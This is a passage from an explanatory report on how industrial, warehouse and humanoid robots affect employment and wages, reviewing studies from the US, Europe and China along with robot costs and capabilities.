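Germany may not be typical of Europe. In *The impact of industrial robots on EU employment and wages*, Francesco Chiacchio and co-authors studied six countries that made up 85.5% of the EU's industrial robot market. They found that one more robot per thousand workers reduced the employment rate by 0.16 to 0.20 percentage points. The losses were clearest among young people and people with a mid-level education, and there was no reliable effect on wages.

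Those figures come from comparing areas, so they should be compared with the American local estimate of 0.39, not the national estimate of 0.2. The European effect is about half the American local one. Germany must be one of the six countries, since no group without it could have such a large share of the market. If robots left total employment in Germany unchanged, losses in the other five countries were probably larger than the six-country average, unless differences in years or methods explain the gap between the German and European results.

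Chung and Lee (2023), in *The Evolving Impact of Robots on Jobs*, studied the same 722 American areas from 2005 to 2016 and estimated the effect of robots separately for different five-year intervals. Areas with more robot exposure lost jobs in the earlier intervals, as before, but gained jobs in the later ones, when the effect on wages also turned positive. ITIF, a Washington think tank that generally favours new technology, puts the later gain at 13 to 16 jobs per robot and treats the study as evidence that robots do not reduce employment overall.

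That conclusion goes too far, because a comparison between areas cannot establish the national effect, whether the local effect is good or bad. The gain is also suspiciously large. Chung and Lee found that the car industry was the main reason for the reversal, but General Motors and Chrysler went bankrupt in 2009. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, employment in making vehicles and parts fell from about 1.1 million in 2005 to under 700,000 in 2009, then recovered to more than 900,000 by 2016. Car towns have the highest exposure to robots, so they would have lost jobs in the early intervals and regained them in the later ones even if robots had no effect. It is hard to separate that recovery from any benefit of the robots.

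The finding may still be partly right. Robots could have helped the surviving plants compete, and newer robots may need more people to work alongside them. Acemoglu and Restrepo also found a smaller, though still negative, effect on employment when they included the years up to 2014. At the very least, the estimate of six jobs lost per robot comes from a particular period, and it would be a mistake to apply it to robots installed today.

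### How much depends on the car industry

Car making is a problem for the earlier American estimates too, because the car industry's share of jobs accounts for 67% of the differences in exposure to robots between areas. If something else hurt car towns between 1990 and 2007, the estimates could easily include that harm as an effect of robots.

Acemoglu and Restrepo split their measure of robot exposure into robots in the car industry and robots elsewhere. On the European measure, each additional car-industry robot per thousand workers lowered the employment rate by 0.46 percentage points, and each additional robot in other industries lowered it by 0.37. The second estimate is less precise, but its plausible range runs from about 0.14 to 0.60, so there is good evidence that robots outside the car industry also reduced employment. The split is imperfect because some makers of metal and plastic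 parts sell mainly to car makers. Leaving out the ten or so areas with the highest exposure, most of them in Michigan, did not weaken the result.

The German results differ in this respect. Dauth and colleagues found that robots in other industries reduced manufacturing employment by about as much as robots in car making did, but the gain in service employment came almost entirely from robots in car making.

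### Chinese imports and other causes

The estimated effect of robots on jobs remained almost unchanged after allowing for Chinese competition, another possible cause of the losses. American imports from China grew enormously in the same years and also hit some manufacturing towns much harder than others, but these were mostly not the towns that robots hit hardest. Within manufacturing, the industries that added the most robots tended to face less new competition from China. Acemoglu and Restrepo estimate that, overall, imports reduced local employment by about two and a half times as much as robots did.

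A more serious doubt is whether European robot adoption is a valid instrument. It is valid only if whatever led European firms to buy robots did not harm American workers other than through robots. If Korean car makers took customers from both American and European firms, and those firms then bought robots to cut costs, European adoption would rise alongside American job losses even if the robots caused none of them.

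Acemoglu and Restrepo found that allowing for exports from Germany, Japan and South Korea made little difference to their results. The industries that added the most robots were also increasing their output, which doesn't fit well with a loss of customers. Areas that were later highly exposed to robots did no worse than others between 1970 and 1990, so the robots did not simply arrive in towns that were already in decline.

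Robots are the simpler explanation for the job losses, but this evidence cannot rule out another cause that began after 1990 and hit the same industries. Such a cause would have to affect plastics, metal products and cars, but not the industries with few robots. It would also have to be distinct from investment in general, since areas whose industries bought more of other kinds of equipment did not lose jobs.

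The size of the estimate depends on whether the comparison adjusts for textile and printing towns, which lost many jobs to imports and digital media and gained few robots. Without that adjustment, these towns make the robot towns look better, and the estimated effect on employment is about 30% smaller. The adjustment seems right, because the decline of textiles has nothing to do with robots, but the figure of six jobs per robot is not exact.

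If displaced workers move away, the town they leave looks less harmed than it was, and the town they move to may look worse off. This seems to have been a modest problem in the United States. In one version of the estimates, one more robot per thousand workers lowered an area's total employment by 2%, and only a quarter of that drop came from a smaller population.

### Why Germany and the United States may differ

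The United States and Germany differ mostly in what happened to jobs outside factories. If a third of the six American jobs lost per robot were in manufacturing, the loss of factory jobs would be about two per robot, close to the German figure of 1.7. The other four American losses would be in shops, construction and other services, while German areas gained two jobs per robot outside manufacturing.

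Job security probably explains part of this. German works councils, which represent a firm's employees, can negotiate to prevent mass layoffs, and dismissing people is expensive. Workers who kept their jobs also kept spending, which helped local shops stay open. Robots raised workers' chances of staying at their plant about twice as much in counties with strong unions as in counties with weak ones. The loss of manufacturing jobs was also only about a third as large where unions were strong. These differences are imprecisely estimated, and counties with strong unions may differ in other ways. Still, they are consistent with evidence from Japan, where large firms also protected their workers and areas that gained robots did not clearly lose employment.

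The size of the market for German cars may explain why German services grew, which job security cannot. Germany exports many of its cars, so a German car maker that cuts its costs can sell more cars worldwide and then buy more services from nearby firms. This would explain why only robots in the car industry were associated with new service jobs. It would also mean that some of Germany's gain came from losses to car workers in other countries, which a study of German counties cannot include.

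The different periods do not explain the gap. When Dauth and colleagues ended their data in 2007, the year the main American estimates end, they found a smaller loss in manufacturing and a slightly larger gain in total employment.

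## 2020 to 2026: what happened to firms and individual workers, and the average across studies

Around 2020, economists began using surveys, customs records and tax data to identify which firms had bought robots. Regional studies cannot do this because the international robot counts are broken down only by industry. The economists found that firms usually employ more people after buying robots, even where their industry or region loses jobs.

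### Spanish firms that bought robots

In *Robots and Firms*, Koch, Manuylov and Smolka (2020) used a yearly survey of about 1,900 Spanish manufacturers that records whether each firm uses robots. They could follow almost 100 of the firms from 1990 to 2016. Those that had adopted robots by 1998 increased their workforce by more than 50% over the next 18 years, while those that never used robots cut theirs by more than 20%.

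Robots probably explain only part of that gap. Firms that later adopted robots already produced more, in total and per worker, and were more likely to export. *Robot Adoption at German Plants* reports similar findings. Among Spanish firms of the same size, those with more skilled workers were less likely to buy robots, presumably because robots could do less of their work.

Koch and colleagues allowed for such differences by comparing how adopters and other firms changed over the same years, and giving more weight to firms without robots that had looked like future adopters. On this comparison, robots raised output by 20 to 25% within four years, and employment by about 10%. Labour costs as a share of output fell by 5 to 7 percentage points, while the average wage stayed the same, according to VoxEU's *Robots and firms*. No group of workers, including the low-skilled, lost jobs at the adopting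 firms.

The robots did save labour, since a firm that makes 25% more with 10% more people needs 12% fewer people per unit. By the break-even formula in the first section, output had to grow by about 14% to keep everyone employed, and it grew by considerably more.

### Losses at competing firms

Some of the extra sales came from competitors. Koch and colleagues estimate that when firms with robots make half of an industry's sales, the firms without robots have 10% fewer jobs than they would if no firm used robots. More of them also close. Productivity in the industry can then rise simply because business moves to firms that were already more efficient, which may account for some of the gain that Graetz and Michaels found.

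Acemoglu, Lelarge and Restrepo (2020), in *Competing with Robots*, studied 55,390 French firms, of which 598 adopted robots between 2010 and 2015. These adopters made up 1% of the firms but 20% of manufacturing employment. According to the paper's appendix, 12 of the 21 firms with more than 5,000 employees adopted robots, compared with 37 of the 34,280 firms with ten or fewer.

Hours worked rose by 10.9% at the French adopters, Robohub reports, but a 20-percentage-point increase in an industry's robot use reduced its employment by 3.2%. These results are compatible, because the 10.9% describes how adopters did compared with other firms. The following invented industry of 1,000 jobs matches both figures:

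| | Jobs before | Jobs after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firms that buy robots | 200 | 211 | +5.5% |
| Their competitors | 800 | 757 | −5.4% |
| Whole industry | 1,000 | 968 | −3.2% |

Employment at firms that adopt robots grows 10.9 percentage points more than at their competitors, but half of that gap comes from job losses at the competitors. These firms add 11 jobs, while the other firms lose 43.

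The labour share also falls when business moves to firms that use robots. Adopters pay a smaller part of their income in wages after they buy robots, and as they grow, they account for more of the industry's income. Acemoglu and colleagues conclude that robots affected the labour share in France as much as they did because the adopters were large and grew faster than their competitors.

### The objection that growing firms buy the robots

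Growing firms, like booming industries, may buy robots and hire people at the same time. A parts maker that wins a large contract, for example, might do both. Giving more weight to similar firms doesn't solve this problem, because researchers can match firms only on what they observe, and they rarely observe a contract under negotiation.

When Koch and colleagues estimated the effect on productivity, they assumed that a firm can't install robots immediately after a sudden rise in demand. This is reasonable for a surprise order but not for growth that managers saw coming. (They found a small gain in productivity, and only among exporters, which have larger markets over which to spread the cost of a robot.)

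The objection applies to the competitors' losses too, since a well-run firm can take customers from others with or without robots. *Robots and Workers* (Acemoglu, Koster and Ozgen, 2025), a study of the Netherlands, deals with this better. It predicted competitors' adoption of robots from adoption in the same industry in South Korea and Taiwan five years earlier, which a Dutch firm's success could not have influenced. Raising competitors' adoption by one standard deviation, a measure of how much firms typically differ, led firms without robots to use 6% less labour and produce 4.4% less. The evidence that robots harm competitors is therefore somewhat stronger than the evidence that they help adopters to grow.

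Researchers still disagree about France. Philippe Aghion and co-authors found that automation increased employment even among unskilled factory workers. But they measured automation by investment in industrial equipment, which includes machines that automate nothing. *Will robot replace workers?* (Guarascio, Piccirillo and Reljic, 2024) reports that Efraim Benmelech and Michal Zator found that German firms with many robots hired more people, but that employment fell slightly in the industries and regions most open to automation. The same pattern appeared in France. Benmelech and Zator also argue that firms buy robots largely because they cannot find staff. If so, some of the tasks that robots take over would otherwise have gone undone.

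### Who gains and who loses within firms

Employment at a firm can grow while some of its workers lose out. Anders Humlum's *Robot Adoption and Labor Market Dynamics* (2019) used Danish records that link workers, firms and robots. Firms that adopted robots produced more but replaced production workers with engineers, researchers and skilled technicians. Humlum attributes a quarter of the fall in production workers' share of Danish employment since 1990 to robots. He also estimates that robots raised average real wages slightly but lowered the real wages of production workers in manufacturing by more than 5%. Older production workers lost the most, because younger ones had time to move into technical jobs. The wage estimates are less certain than the changes in staff because they come from a model of how people switch occupations.

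German evidence is more favourable. In *Robots, Occupations, and Worker Age* (2024), Liuchun Deng and co-authors linked a survey of manufacturing plants to social security records. After a plant adopted robots, employment grew most in the least routine occupations and among young workers. No occupation or age group lost jobs overall, though many more low-skilled workers joined and left. Deng and co-authors concluded that displacement by robots depends on a worker's occupation, not age, while the new tasks go mostly to the young.

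This seems to contradict the regional finding that young Germans lost the most factory openings. Both can be true if plants with robots recruit young people while their competitors stop hiring, as in the French example.

The Dutch study, which covers 2009 to 2020, has the most detailed results for individuals. It compares exposed workers, whose tasks robots can do, with their colleagues. Acemoglu and colleagues identified exposed workers in three ways: by routine manual work, by occupations such as welding that robots can perform, and by low education (at most about ten years of school). The first two definitions each cover roughly a tenth of workers in Dutch industry.

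The table gives estimates that follow the same person over time, because firms that adopted robots already employed people with higher earning potential, especially in jobs that robots cannot do. These firms paid about €32 an hour on average, while other firms paid less than €24. In a simple comparison that does not account for this difference, hourly wages fell by about 5% for routine manual workers after their firm adopted robots and rose by about 3.5% for everyone else.

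| Workers whose tasks robots can do | Change in their hourly wage | Change for other workers | Gap within the same firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine manual workers | −0.8%, not significant | +1.5% | −2.3% |
| Workers in replaceable occupations | −1.4%, not significant | +1.4% | −2.6% |
| Workers with low education | −1.3%, not significant | +1.8% | −3.4% |

The gap between colleagues is the most reliable result because it is statistically significant under all three definitions, whereas the fall in pay for the workers most at risk could be due to chance. Those workers also became about 1.2 percentage points less likely than their colleagues to stay employed. Dutch law makes dismissal difficult, so the effect could be larger elsewhere.

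Total hours at adopting firms rose by 4.3%, but the hours of existing workers fell by around 2%, so the growth must have come from new recruits. Workers aged 55 and over did worse than younger ones, and women did worse than men.

Robots also affected people at firms that had none. When competitors adopted robots, workers whose tasks robots could do earned less than their colleagues, probably because their employers lost business. The colleagues' hourly pay rose by about 3% for each standard deviation increase in competitors' adoption. Acemoglu et al. suggest that adopters were hiring workers like these colleagues, so other firms had to pay more to keep them.

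The study counts a Dutch firm as adopting robots if it had imported more than about €2,500 worth of them, and only 218 of the 46,914 firms had. That amount would hardly buy a large welding robot, but other thresholds gave very similar results. The study still counts firms that bought their robots from a Dutch supplier as having none. Misclassifying firms usually makes an estimated effect smaller.

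### Automation and American wage inequality

People who leave a firm or industry can disappear from studies of firms. Acemoglu and Restrepo's *Tasks, Automation, and the Rise in U.S. Wage Inequality* (2022) avoids this by comparing about 500 groups of Americans, defined by characteristics such as education, age, sex and ethnicity, wherever they worked between 1980 and 2016. For each group, the researchers estimated how much of its work machines had taken over:

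task displacement = sum over industries of [share of the group's pay earned in the industry × how concentrated the group is in routine jobs there × fall in the industry's labour share due to automation]

Suppose automation lowers the labour share in one industry by 20% and has no effect elsewhere. A group of men without a high-school diploma earns 40% of its pay in that industry and is 1.5 times as likely as the average worker there to do a routine job. Its task displacement is 0.4 × 1.5 × 20%, or 12%. A group of graduates earns 10% of its pay there and is half as likely as average to do a routine job, so its task displacement is 0.1 × 0.5 × 20%, or 1%.

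Wages grew much more slowly in the groups of workers with more task displacement. Acemoglu and Restrepo calculate that task displacement accounts for 50 to 70% of the changes in the American wage structure over the period. The result changed little when they allowed for weaker unions, firms' market power and other kinds of investment.

Robots can explain only a small part of this estimate, because the study also covers specialised software and other automatic machinery. The United States still had only about 0.4 robots per thousand workers in the early 1990s, when inequality had already been rising for more than ten years. The estimate also describes differences between groups, so it would be the same if all wages had risen by 10% more.

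This helps explain how automation can change wages a great deal while raising productivity only modestly. So-so machines move income from some workers to others, and to the owners of capital, without adding much to total income.

The wage effects of robots look better in Europe. *The effects of automation on workers' wages* (Madoń, 2024) covers 20 European countries between 2010 and 2018 and finds that manual workers' pay rose, relative to the national median, in sectors that added more robots. For manual workers in non-routine jobs, the gain was more than twice as large in Eastern Europe as in Western Europe. Madoń links the spread of robots in Eastern Europe to investment by international firms and the expansion of whole sectors, mainly the car industry. In Western Europe, the share of routine manual workers shrank as robots spread. Sector averages exclude workers who left, so average pay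 can rise even if those workers now earn less.

### European sectors with and without robots in 1995

Robots may also do more harm in workplaces that are already highly automated. Bosone, Gambacorta and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Robots, ICT and employment*, a Bank for International Settlements working paper, using data on 301 country-sector pairs from 1995 to 2020. Across the whole sample, employment grew slightly faster in sectors that added more robots, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

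The results changed when Bosone and colleagues separated sectors with no robots in 1995 from those with some. They also accounted for investment in information and communication technology (ICT), such as computers and networks, measured as a percentage of a sector's fixed assets. The table gives the change in yearly employment growth when a sector adds one standard deviation more robots.

| | Low ICT investment | High ICT investment |
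|---|---|---|
| No robots in 1995 | +0.2 points | +0.4 points |
| Some robots in 1995 | +0.8 points | −0.4 points |

More robots therefore went with more jobs if either of two conditions held: the sector had started without robots, or it invested little in ICT. For sectors that already had robots, the estimates amount to roughly

change in yearly employment growth = 0.84 − 1.12 × ICT investment

so the effect turns negative when ICT investment exceeds about 0.75% of fixed assets. A possible reason is that a factory's first robots require it to hire and train people, while a factory that already has robots, software and experienced staff can more easily use additional robots to replace workers.

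The evidence for job losses is weaker than the evidence for gains. In the study's estimates, the negative effect is statistically significant only where ICT investment exceeds 1.4% of fixed assets, which is true of 5% of the sample. The −0.4 in the table is for a sector that invests about 1.1%, so it could be due to chance. The 20 countries also don't include Spain or Germany, which has more robots than any other country in Europe. The study has no instrumental variable, so it can't rule out that sectors bought robots because they were growing.

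### Slovakia's near-zero effects

Slovakia makes more cars per head than any other country. It had almost no robots in 2004, but by 2022 it had about 4.5 per thousand workers, nearly as high a rate as Germany's. If robots usually eliminated many jobs, the effect should be easy to see there.

In *Engines of Change*, Bělín (2026) followed nearly all Slovak employment contracts over this period. He instrumented Slovak robot adoption with the number of robots in eight countries outside Europe, including China, Japan and the United States. The spread of robots between 2011 and 2019 accounted for about 0.8% of wages in 2019. Using a different measure, based on firms' tax credits for research, he estimated a gain of only 0.05%.

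Robots accounted for about 0.9% of dismissals from 2004 to 2010 and had no clear effect on dismissals after that. Bělín also compared occupations using survey data and again found effects close to zero for both men and women.

These estimates are precise enough to rule out large losses for people who already had jobs. They are less informative about people firms never hired, and reduced hiring accounted for most of the factory job losses in German regions. Bělín also found no consistent decline in firms' total employment, but those estimates are much less precise and cover only 2017 to 2022.

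Slovakia also meets one of the two conditions for job gains in the Bank for International Settlements study, because most of its industries started without robots. A foreign company that opens a new robot-equipped car plant in Slovakia creates jobs and displaces nobody there, though it may close an older plant in another country.

### How a meta-analysis combines the studies

Because so many results conflict, economists have turned to meta-analysis, which uses statistics to combine the findings of many studies. Guarascio and colleagues collected 644 estimates of robots' effect on employment from 33 studies, 19 of which also provided a total of 195 estimates for wages.

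The studies measure robots and jobs in different units, so the researchers converted every estimate into a partial correlation, which runs from −1 to 1:

*r* = *t*/√(*t*² + *df*)

Here *t* is the estimate divided by its standard error, which measures the estimate's uncertainty, and *df* is roughly the number of observations. An estimate with a *t* of −2 from 400 observations becomes −0.1. The averages were −0.02 for employment and −0.03 for wages, both very close to zero.

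Publication bias can make a plain average misleading. Suppose robots have no effect on wages. Small studies would then produce widely scattered estimates, some positive and some negative, while large studies would produce estimates near zero. If researchers published only the negative results from small studies, the published average would be negative even though the true effect was zero. To detect such bias, analysts check whether less precise studies report systematically different effects:

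reported effect = true effect + bias × standard error

Guarascio and colleagues found no clear bias in the employment estimates, and the corrected effect was still about zero. For wages, they found a strong bias towards negative results in the simplest version of the test, and the effect was only about −0.005 according to the most precise estimates. But the sign of bias disappeared when they gave each study equal weight, so a few studies with many estimates may have caused it.

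Larger reviews of wage studies reached a similar average. Logchies, Coupé and Reed (2024), in *Do Robots Decrease Humans' Wages?*, found no clear evidence of a sizeable effect in 2,586 estimates from 52 studies. Jurkat, Klump and Schneider (2025), in *Robots and wages*, collected 2,468 estimates from 55 papers and also put the overall effect close to zero. They found little publication bias in general, except in research on the United States, where the bias was towards negative results. Schneider found a strong bias towards positive results in research on productivity.

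### What an average near zero can hide

Averages can hide gains and losses that cancel out. If a tenth of workers lose 9% of their pay and everyone else gains 1%, the average change is zero. In the European sectors, for example, the overall effect of robots was unclear even though some groups of sectors had sizeable gains and others may have had losses.

The meta-analysis of employment also combines estimates of different effects. In the French study, an increase of 10.9% at adopting firms and a fall of 3.2% across an industry are parts of the same process. An average of such estimates describes neither the firms nor the industry, and it would rise if economists published more studies of firms.

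Another drawback of partial correlations is that they do not measure the number of jobs gained or lost. One study in the review by Guarascio and colleagues covered nearly 800,000 firms. With that many observations, an estimate ten times its standard error, which is very unlikely to be due to chance, becomes a partial correlation of only 0.01. That correlation would be the same whether each robot eliminated one job or six. A small average therefore means that robots explain little of the variation in employment, which is unsurprising when most firms have no robots.

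Guarascio and colleagues found that estimates were more negative for the United States and more positive for non-routine jobs. Estimates were also more favourable to robots in studies that did not try to separate cause from effect, as one would expect if growing firms and industries buy robots. The published version, *Robots vs. Workers* (2025), also reports worse outcomes in manufacturing and in middle-skilled occupations.

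Jurkat and colleagues made similar comparisons for wages and found no economically significant effect in any group of countries or workers, so the average probably does not hide large pay cuts for a group as broad as low-skilled workers. It could still hide losses among machine operators, because a category like "low-skilled" also includes cleaners and shop assistants, whose work industrial robots do not do.

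## 2021 to 2026: what humanoid and warehouse robots can do and what they cost

Cleaners, shop assistants and nurses work in places built for people, among objects that are seldom in the same position twice. Industrial robots can do little of that work, and companies are developing humanoid robots to do some of it. When Tesla announced its humanoid, Optimus, in August 2021, it showed only a dancer in a robot costume. Tesla and many other firms, most of them American or Chinese, have since built working humanoids.

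A human shape could in principle save firms from rebuilding their workplaces. But a robot's form also affects its stability, safety, energy use and cost, as Stanford's *Robotics* (2026) points out. A two-legged robot can fall over, and wheels are cheaper on a flat warehouse floor. *Where Autonomy Works* (Rivière and Denain, 2026), a survey for the research group Epoch AI, concluded that the human shape is rarely the best one for industrial work. It has a clearer advantage in homes.

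### How robots learn movements from people

The Unimate repeated positions that an operator had recorded, and most industrial robots still work in much the same way. With learned control, a neural network (a program with millions or billions of adjustable numbers) calculates the movements, so nobody has to specify them. Its inputs are camera images, the positions of the robot's joints and often an instruction such as "fold the towel". It calculates the next small movement several times a second, so the robot can respond if the towel slips.

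To produce training data, a person usually steers the robot through the task while a computer records what the cameras showed and how the person moved. Training then adjusts the network until its movements match the person's as closely as possible. In the simplest version, it minimises

error = average over all recorded moments of (network's movement − person's movement)²

Developers now usually start with a network already trained on text and images, on video, or on data from many other robots, and adapt it to a particular task. The Toyota Research Institute compared this approach with networks trained on only one task, in 1,800 real trials and 47,000 simulated ones. According to Rivière and Denain, the adapted network did at least as well on nearly every task.

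Learned control could make robots much cheaper to set up. In the 1980s, when a factory installed a robot to load a machine, the robot itself made up less than half the cost. If a worker could teach a robot a new job in an afternoon, even a small workshop with short production runs might find one worth buying.

General-purpose AI models may lower the cost of setting up robots too. *Project Fetch* (Ilie, Freeman and Troy, 2026) tested Anthropic's AI models on tasks with a four-legged robot. Claude Opus 4.7, working alone, was about 20 times faster than the fastest team of employees had been less than a year earlier. The employees were not robotics experts, so an experienced engineer would have narrowed the gap. But the best Claude model at the time of that earlier test could not connect to the robot by itself.

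### Data, hands and reliability

Developers of language models could collect training text from the internet, but no similar store of recorded robot movements exists. *China's Humanoid Robots Aren't Smart Enough to Take Your Job* (Chen, Baptista and Park, 2026) describes a centre in Liuzhou, in southern China, where people wearing headsets guide humanoids through sorting crates, packaging noodles and making coffee. A novice might get one usable movement from 300 attempts, and an experienced trainer one from 50. If each attempt takes a minute, the experienced trainer produces about one usable movement an hour. The regional government spent $18 million on the robots and related equipment, and staff said the centre had no clear path to profit.

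More recordings help only if the robot can apply what it has learned to new objects and places, an ability engineers call transfer. Rivière and Denain consider this the main bottleneck, because most demonstrations show a robot in the setting where it learned the task. In one exception, the American company Physical Intelligence trained a model on data from about 104 homes, and its robots could then tidy bedrooms in homes that were not in the training data, though they often failed on the first try.

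Researchers disagree about whether more data will be enough. *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising an article in MIT Technology Review, reports that Jonathan Hurst of Agility Robotics considers the idea that it will be enough fundamentally flawed. The AI researcher Yann LeCun argues that methods that succeeded with language don't work for robots. But a newer Physical Intelligence model almost managed to load a sweet potato into an air fryer, a task it had not been trained on.

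Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who co-founded the company behind the Roomba vacuum, argued in a September 2025 essay that humanoids would not learn dexterity from video. A human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors, which people constantly use to adjust their grip. Video does not record touch, and neither do most systems for steering robots. Brooks also warned that larger robots are much more dangerous when they fall, since a robot twice as tall with the same proportions weighs eight times as much.

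Touch may matter less for some tasks than Brooks suggests. Physical Intelligence's robot put a key in a lock and turned it without any force sensing. But it took about five times as long as a person, and nobody has shown that it can open other locks. Brooks also co-founded a company that makes wheeled warehouse robots, so he has a commercial interest.

Even a small failure rate matters, because most jobs involve many steps. If each step succeeds with probability *p* and the robot cannot correct its mistakes, a job with *n* steps succeeds with probability *p*ⁿ. A ten-step job succeeds only 60% of the time if each step is 95% reliable, and 99% of the time if each step is 99.9% reliable. Roboticists interviewed by Rivière and Denain estimate that warehouse robots already pick up goods with more than 99% reliability, but the task is short and a person can help when the robot gets stuck. Physical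 Intelligence's robots succeeded only about 52% of the time on a set of difficult household tasks that included using a key.

### Humanoids in paid work

Some humanoids now have paying customers. In *Tesla and Amazon are building the workforce a 1921 play imagined*, Alexander (2026) reports that Agility Robotics listed its shares in November 2026 and says it has more than $300 million of committed orders, spread over several years, from customers including Amazon and Toyota's Canadian factories. Agility's robot, Digit, mostly carries plastic tubs. By November 2025, after about a year and a half of commercial work, it had moved more than 100,000 of them at a warehouse in Georgia, which would take a person moving two a minute about five months of full-time work.

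Figure, a Californian company, placed humanoids at BMW's plant in South Carolina for eleven months, where they loaded sheet-metal parts into a welding fixture. Figure says they ran for about 1,250 hours and loaded more than 90,000 parts. This was real production work, but it totaled fewer hours than one full-time employee works in a year.

Tesla says it has begun producing its humanoid robot, Optimus, on a former car line in Fremont, California, according to Alexander. But Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, told investors in January 2026 that the robots then in Tesla's factories were there mainly to learn and did no significant work. Hyundai, which owns the robot maker Boston Dynamics, plans to have its humanoid, Atlas, sort parts at a car plant in Georgia from 2028 and help with assembly from 2030. Hyundai's Korean union responded that no such robot would enter its members' factories without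 an agreement.

Chinese companies ship the most humanoids. The market research firm Omdia estimated that manufacturers shipped about 13,000 worldwide in 2025, more than 5,000 of them from AgiBot and about 4,200 from Unitree. Many went to universities or to training centres like the one in Liuzhou, or were used for entertainment. Robot makers and researchers told Chen and colleagues that the hardware was excellent but that the robots lacked the intelligence for general-purpose work. An executive at UBTech, which sells humanoids to factories, told the Financial Times in early 2026 that its latest model was 30 to 50% as productive as a person, and only at certain tasks, such as stacking boxes.

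The machines that work fastest are mostly not humanoid, as these examples from Rivière and Denain show:

| Robot | Task | Pace relative to a person | Paid work or demonstration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon's Vulcan, a fixed arm | Storing and picking goods | Nearly equal | Paid work |
| Boston Dynamics' Stretch, an arm on a wheeled base | Unloading boxes | Apparently faster | Paid work |
| CATL's humanoids | Plugging connectors into batteries | Equal, by the company's account | Paid work |
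| DYNA's robot arms | Folding napkins | About 60% | 24-hour trial; paid work on towels |
| Figure's humanoid | Sorting packages | About 25% | One-hour demonstration |
| Physical Intelligence's robot | Opening a lock with a key | About 20% | Demonstration |

The strongest case for humanoids in the table is at CATL, a Chinese battery maker, where they handle cables, which are hard for robots because they bend. CATL claims 99% reliability. Figure's demonstration was more informative than most because it ran for an hour without cuts and showed the robot recovering from its mistakes. But at 95% accuracy, a robot sorting 300 packages an hour would get 15 of them wrong.

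### Amazon's robots and the people it may not hire

Amazon has more robots than any other company outside manufacturing. It bought Kiva Systems, a maker of wheeled warehouse robots, in 2012 and now has more than a million robots, most of which have little autonomy. Many carry shelves of goods to workers, who used to walk miles a day to fetch the goods themselves. Amazon's robots are service robots, so they are not among the world's five million industrial robots.

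In October 2025 The New York Times published details of internal Amazon documents. The robotics team expected automation to let the company avoid hiring more than 160,000 Americans by 2027, saving about 30 cents on each item it picked, packed and delivered. Amazon hoped to sell twice as many products by 2033 without adding to its American workforce, avoiding more than 600,000 hires. Its warehouse in Shreveport, Louisiana, used about 1,000 robots and already employed a quarter fewer people than it would have needed without automation.

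Amazon replied that the documents were incomplete and showed the view of one team, not the company's overall hiring strategy. It also said it planned to hire 250,000 people for the coming holiday season. Those plans are weak evidence about employment in 2033, because most seasonal jobs are temporary and Amazon could hire just as many people each winter while its permanent workforce stopped growing. The objection about a single team is stronger, since a robotics department has reason to promise large savings when it asks for money.

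Amazon had about 1.2 million employees in the United States at the time. If it would otherwise have needed 1.8 million by 2033, the plan would reduce the labour it needs by a third without layoffs. Existing employees could keep their jobs while new applicants found fewer openings, as happened in German regions that gained robots. Amazon's employment figures might also miss part of the loss, because if robots help it take business from other shops, those shops' employees lose work too, as happened at French firms whose competitors automated.

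The productivity effect may be small for individual customers. Even if Amazon passes on all of a 30-cent saving, the price of a $30 item falls by only 1%.

### What an hour of humanoid work costs

To compare a robot with an employee, a firm needs the cost of a human-equivalent hour, meaning the work that a person does in an hour:

cost per human-equivalent hour = (price ÷ hours of life + upkeep + supervision) ÷ pace

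Suppose a humanoid costs $50,000 and lasts 20,000 hours, or five years at 4,000 hours a year. The purchase price comes to $2.50 an hour. Repairs and electricity add $1.50, and a supervisor who costs $30 an hour and looks after five robots adds $6, for a total of $10. If the robot works at 40% of human pace, the middle of UBTech's range, the work a person does in an hour costs $25. The worker in the first section's example cost the same, so the firm would save nothing by switching.

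| Change to the example | Cost per human-equivalent hour |
|---|---|
| None | $25.00 |
| Upkeep costs half as much | $23.13 |
| The robot's price halves | $21.88 |
| The robot is free | $18.75 |
| One person supervises ten robots | $17.50 |
| Pace doubles to 80% | $12.50 |
| Pace falls to 25% | $40.00 |
| The robot lasts half as long | $31.25 |

The robot's pace matters most because all the costs are divided by it. Supervision is the next most important factor, and it depends largely on reliability, since one person can look after more robots if each needs help less often. Halving the robot's price saves only about $3.

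Rivière and Denain argue that a slow robot can compensate by working 20 hours a day. This works for daily output but only partly for cost, because longer hours spread the purchase price over more work while the firm still pays for supervision and most of the upkeep every hour. At a quarter of human pace, the robot in the example would cost at least $30 an hour even if the firm got it for free.

The same formula can easily produce both figures in the headline of *Does a robot cost $2 or $35 an hour?*, a commentary by two investors and advisers, Chaddha and Minevich (2026). A $20,000 robot would cost $2 an hour if it lasted 20,000 hours, needed $1 of upkeep an hour and worked at human pace without supervision. The robot in the earlier example would cost $35 an hour if its pace dropped to 29%.

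The example leaves out installation and computing, and computing may be expensive for the most capable systems. *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026), by Playground, which sells evaluations of robot software, projects that within a year the best system could complete 90% of the hardest tasks on a leading benchmark for about $12 each. A person paid $25 an hour who needed five minutes for such a task would cost about $2.

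### Anthropic's index of robot exposure

Robots can do a great deal of work but do very little of it because of their hourly cost. Anthropic's *What work can robots do?* (2026) tried to measure this gap across the American economy. The company had its model Claude rate about 19,000 tasks from some 900 occupations on four levels: a robot cannot do the task, can do it only in a place designed for robots (such as an assembly line), can do it in an orderly workplace (such as a warehouse), or can do it somewhere unpredictable (such as a public road).

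Physical tasks take up 46% of American working hours, according to *로봇, 육체 업무 74% 수행 가능⋯사람보다 싼 일은 0.3%에 그쳐* (최, 2026), a Korean news report on the study. Robots can do 74% of that physical work, or 34% of all working hours, in at least one kind of setting. Robots and language models together could do about 80% of all work in this sense. Drivers and warehouse workers are highly exposed to robots, while nurses and general repairers are not. Exposed workers are more likely to be men, to have less education and to earn less.

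But robots were cheaper than people for only 0.3% of tasks. Packing was one of the few occupations in which robots could compete on cost, and they could do 97% of its tasks. Welding shows why so few tasks are cheaper to automate. A robot with cameras can weld, but a welder also moves large parts, climbs ladders and checks the results. Automating all of that would cost about five times as much as employing the welder.

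Anthropic calculated that if robot prices keep falling at their past rate, robots will be cheaper than people for 10% of tasks in 40 years. It also found that over the previous 50 years, wages and employment had fallen more in jobs with greater exposure to robots. Each year, robots had become able to do about 2% of the physical work they previously could not do. At that rate, the share of physical work that robots cannot do would fall only from 26% to about 21% in ten years.

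### Whether the ratings are right

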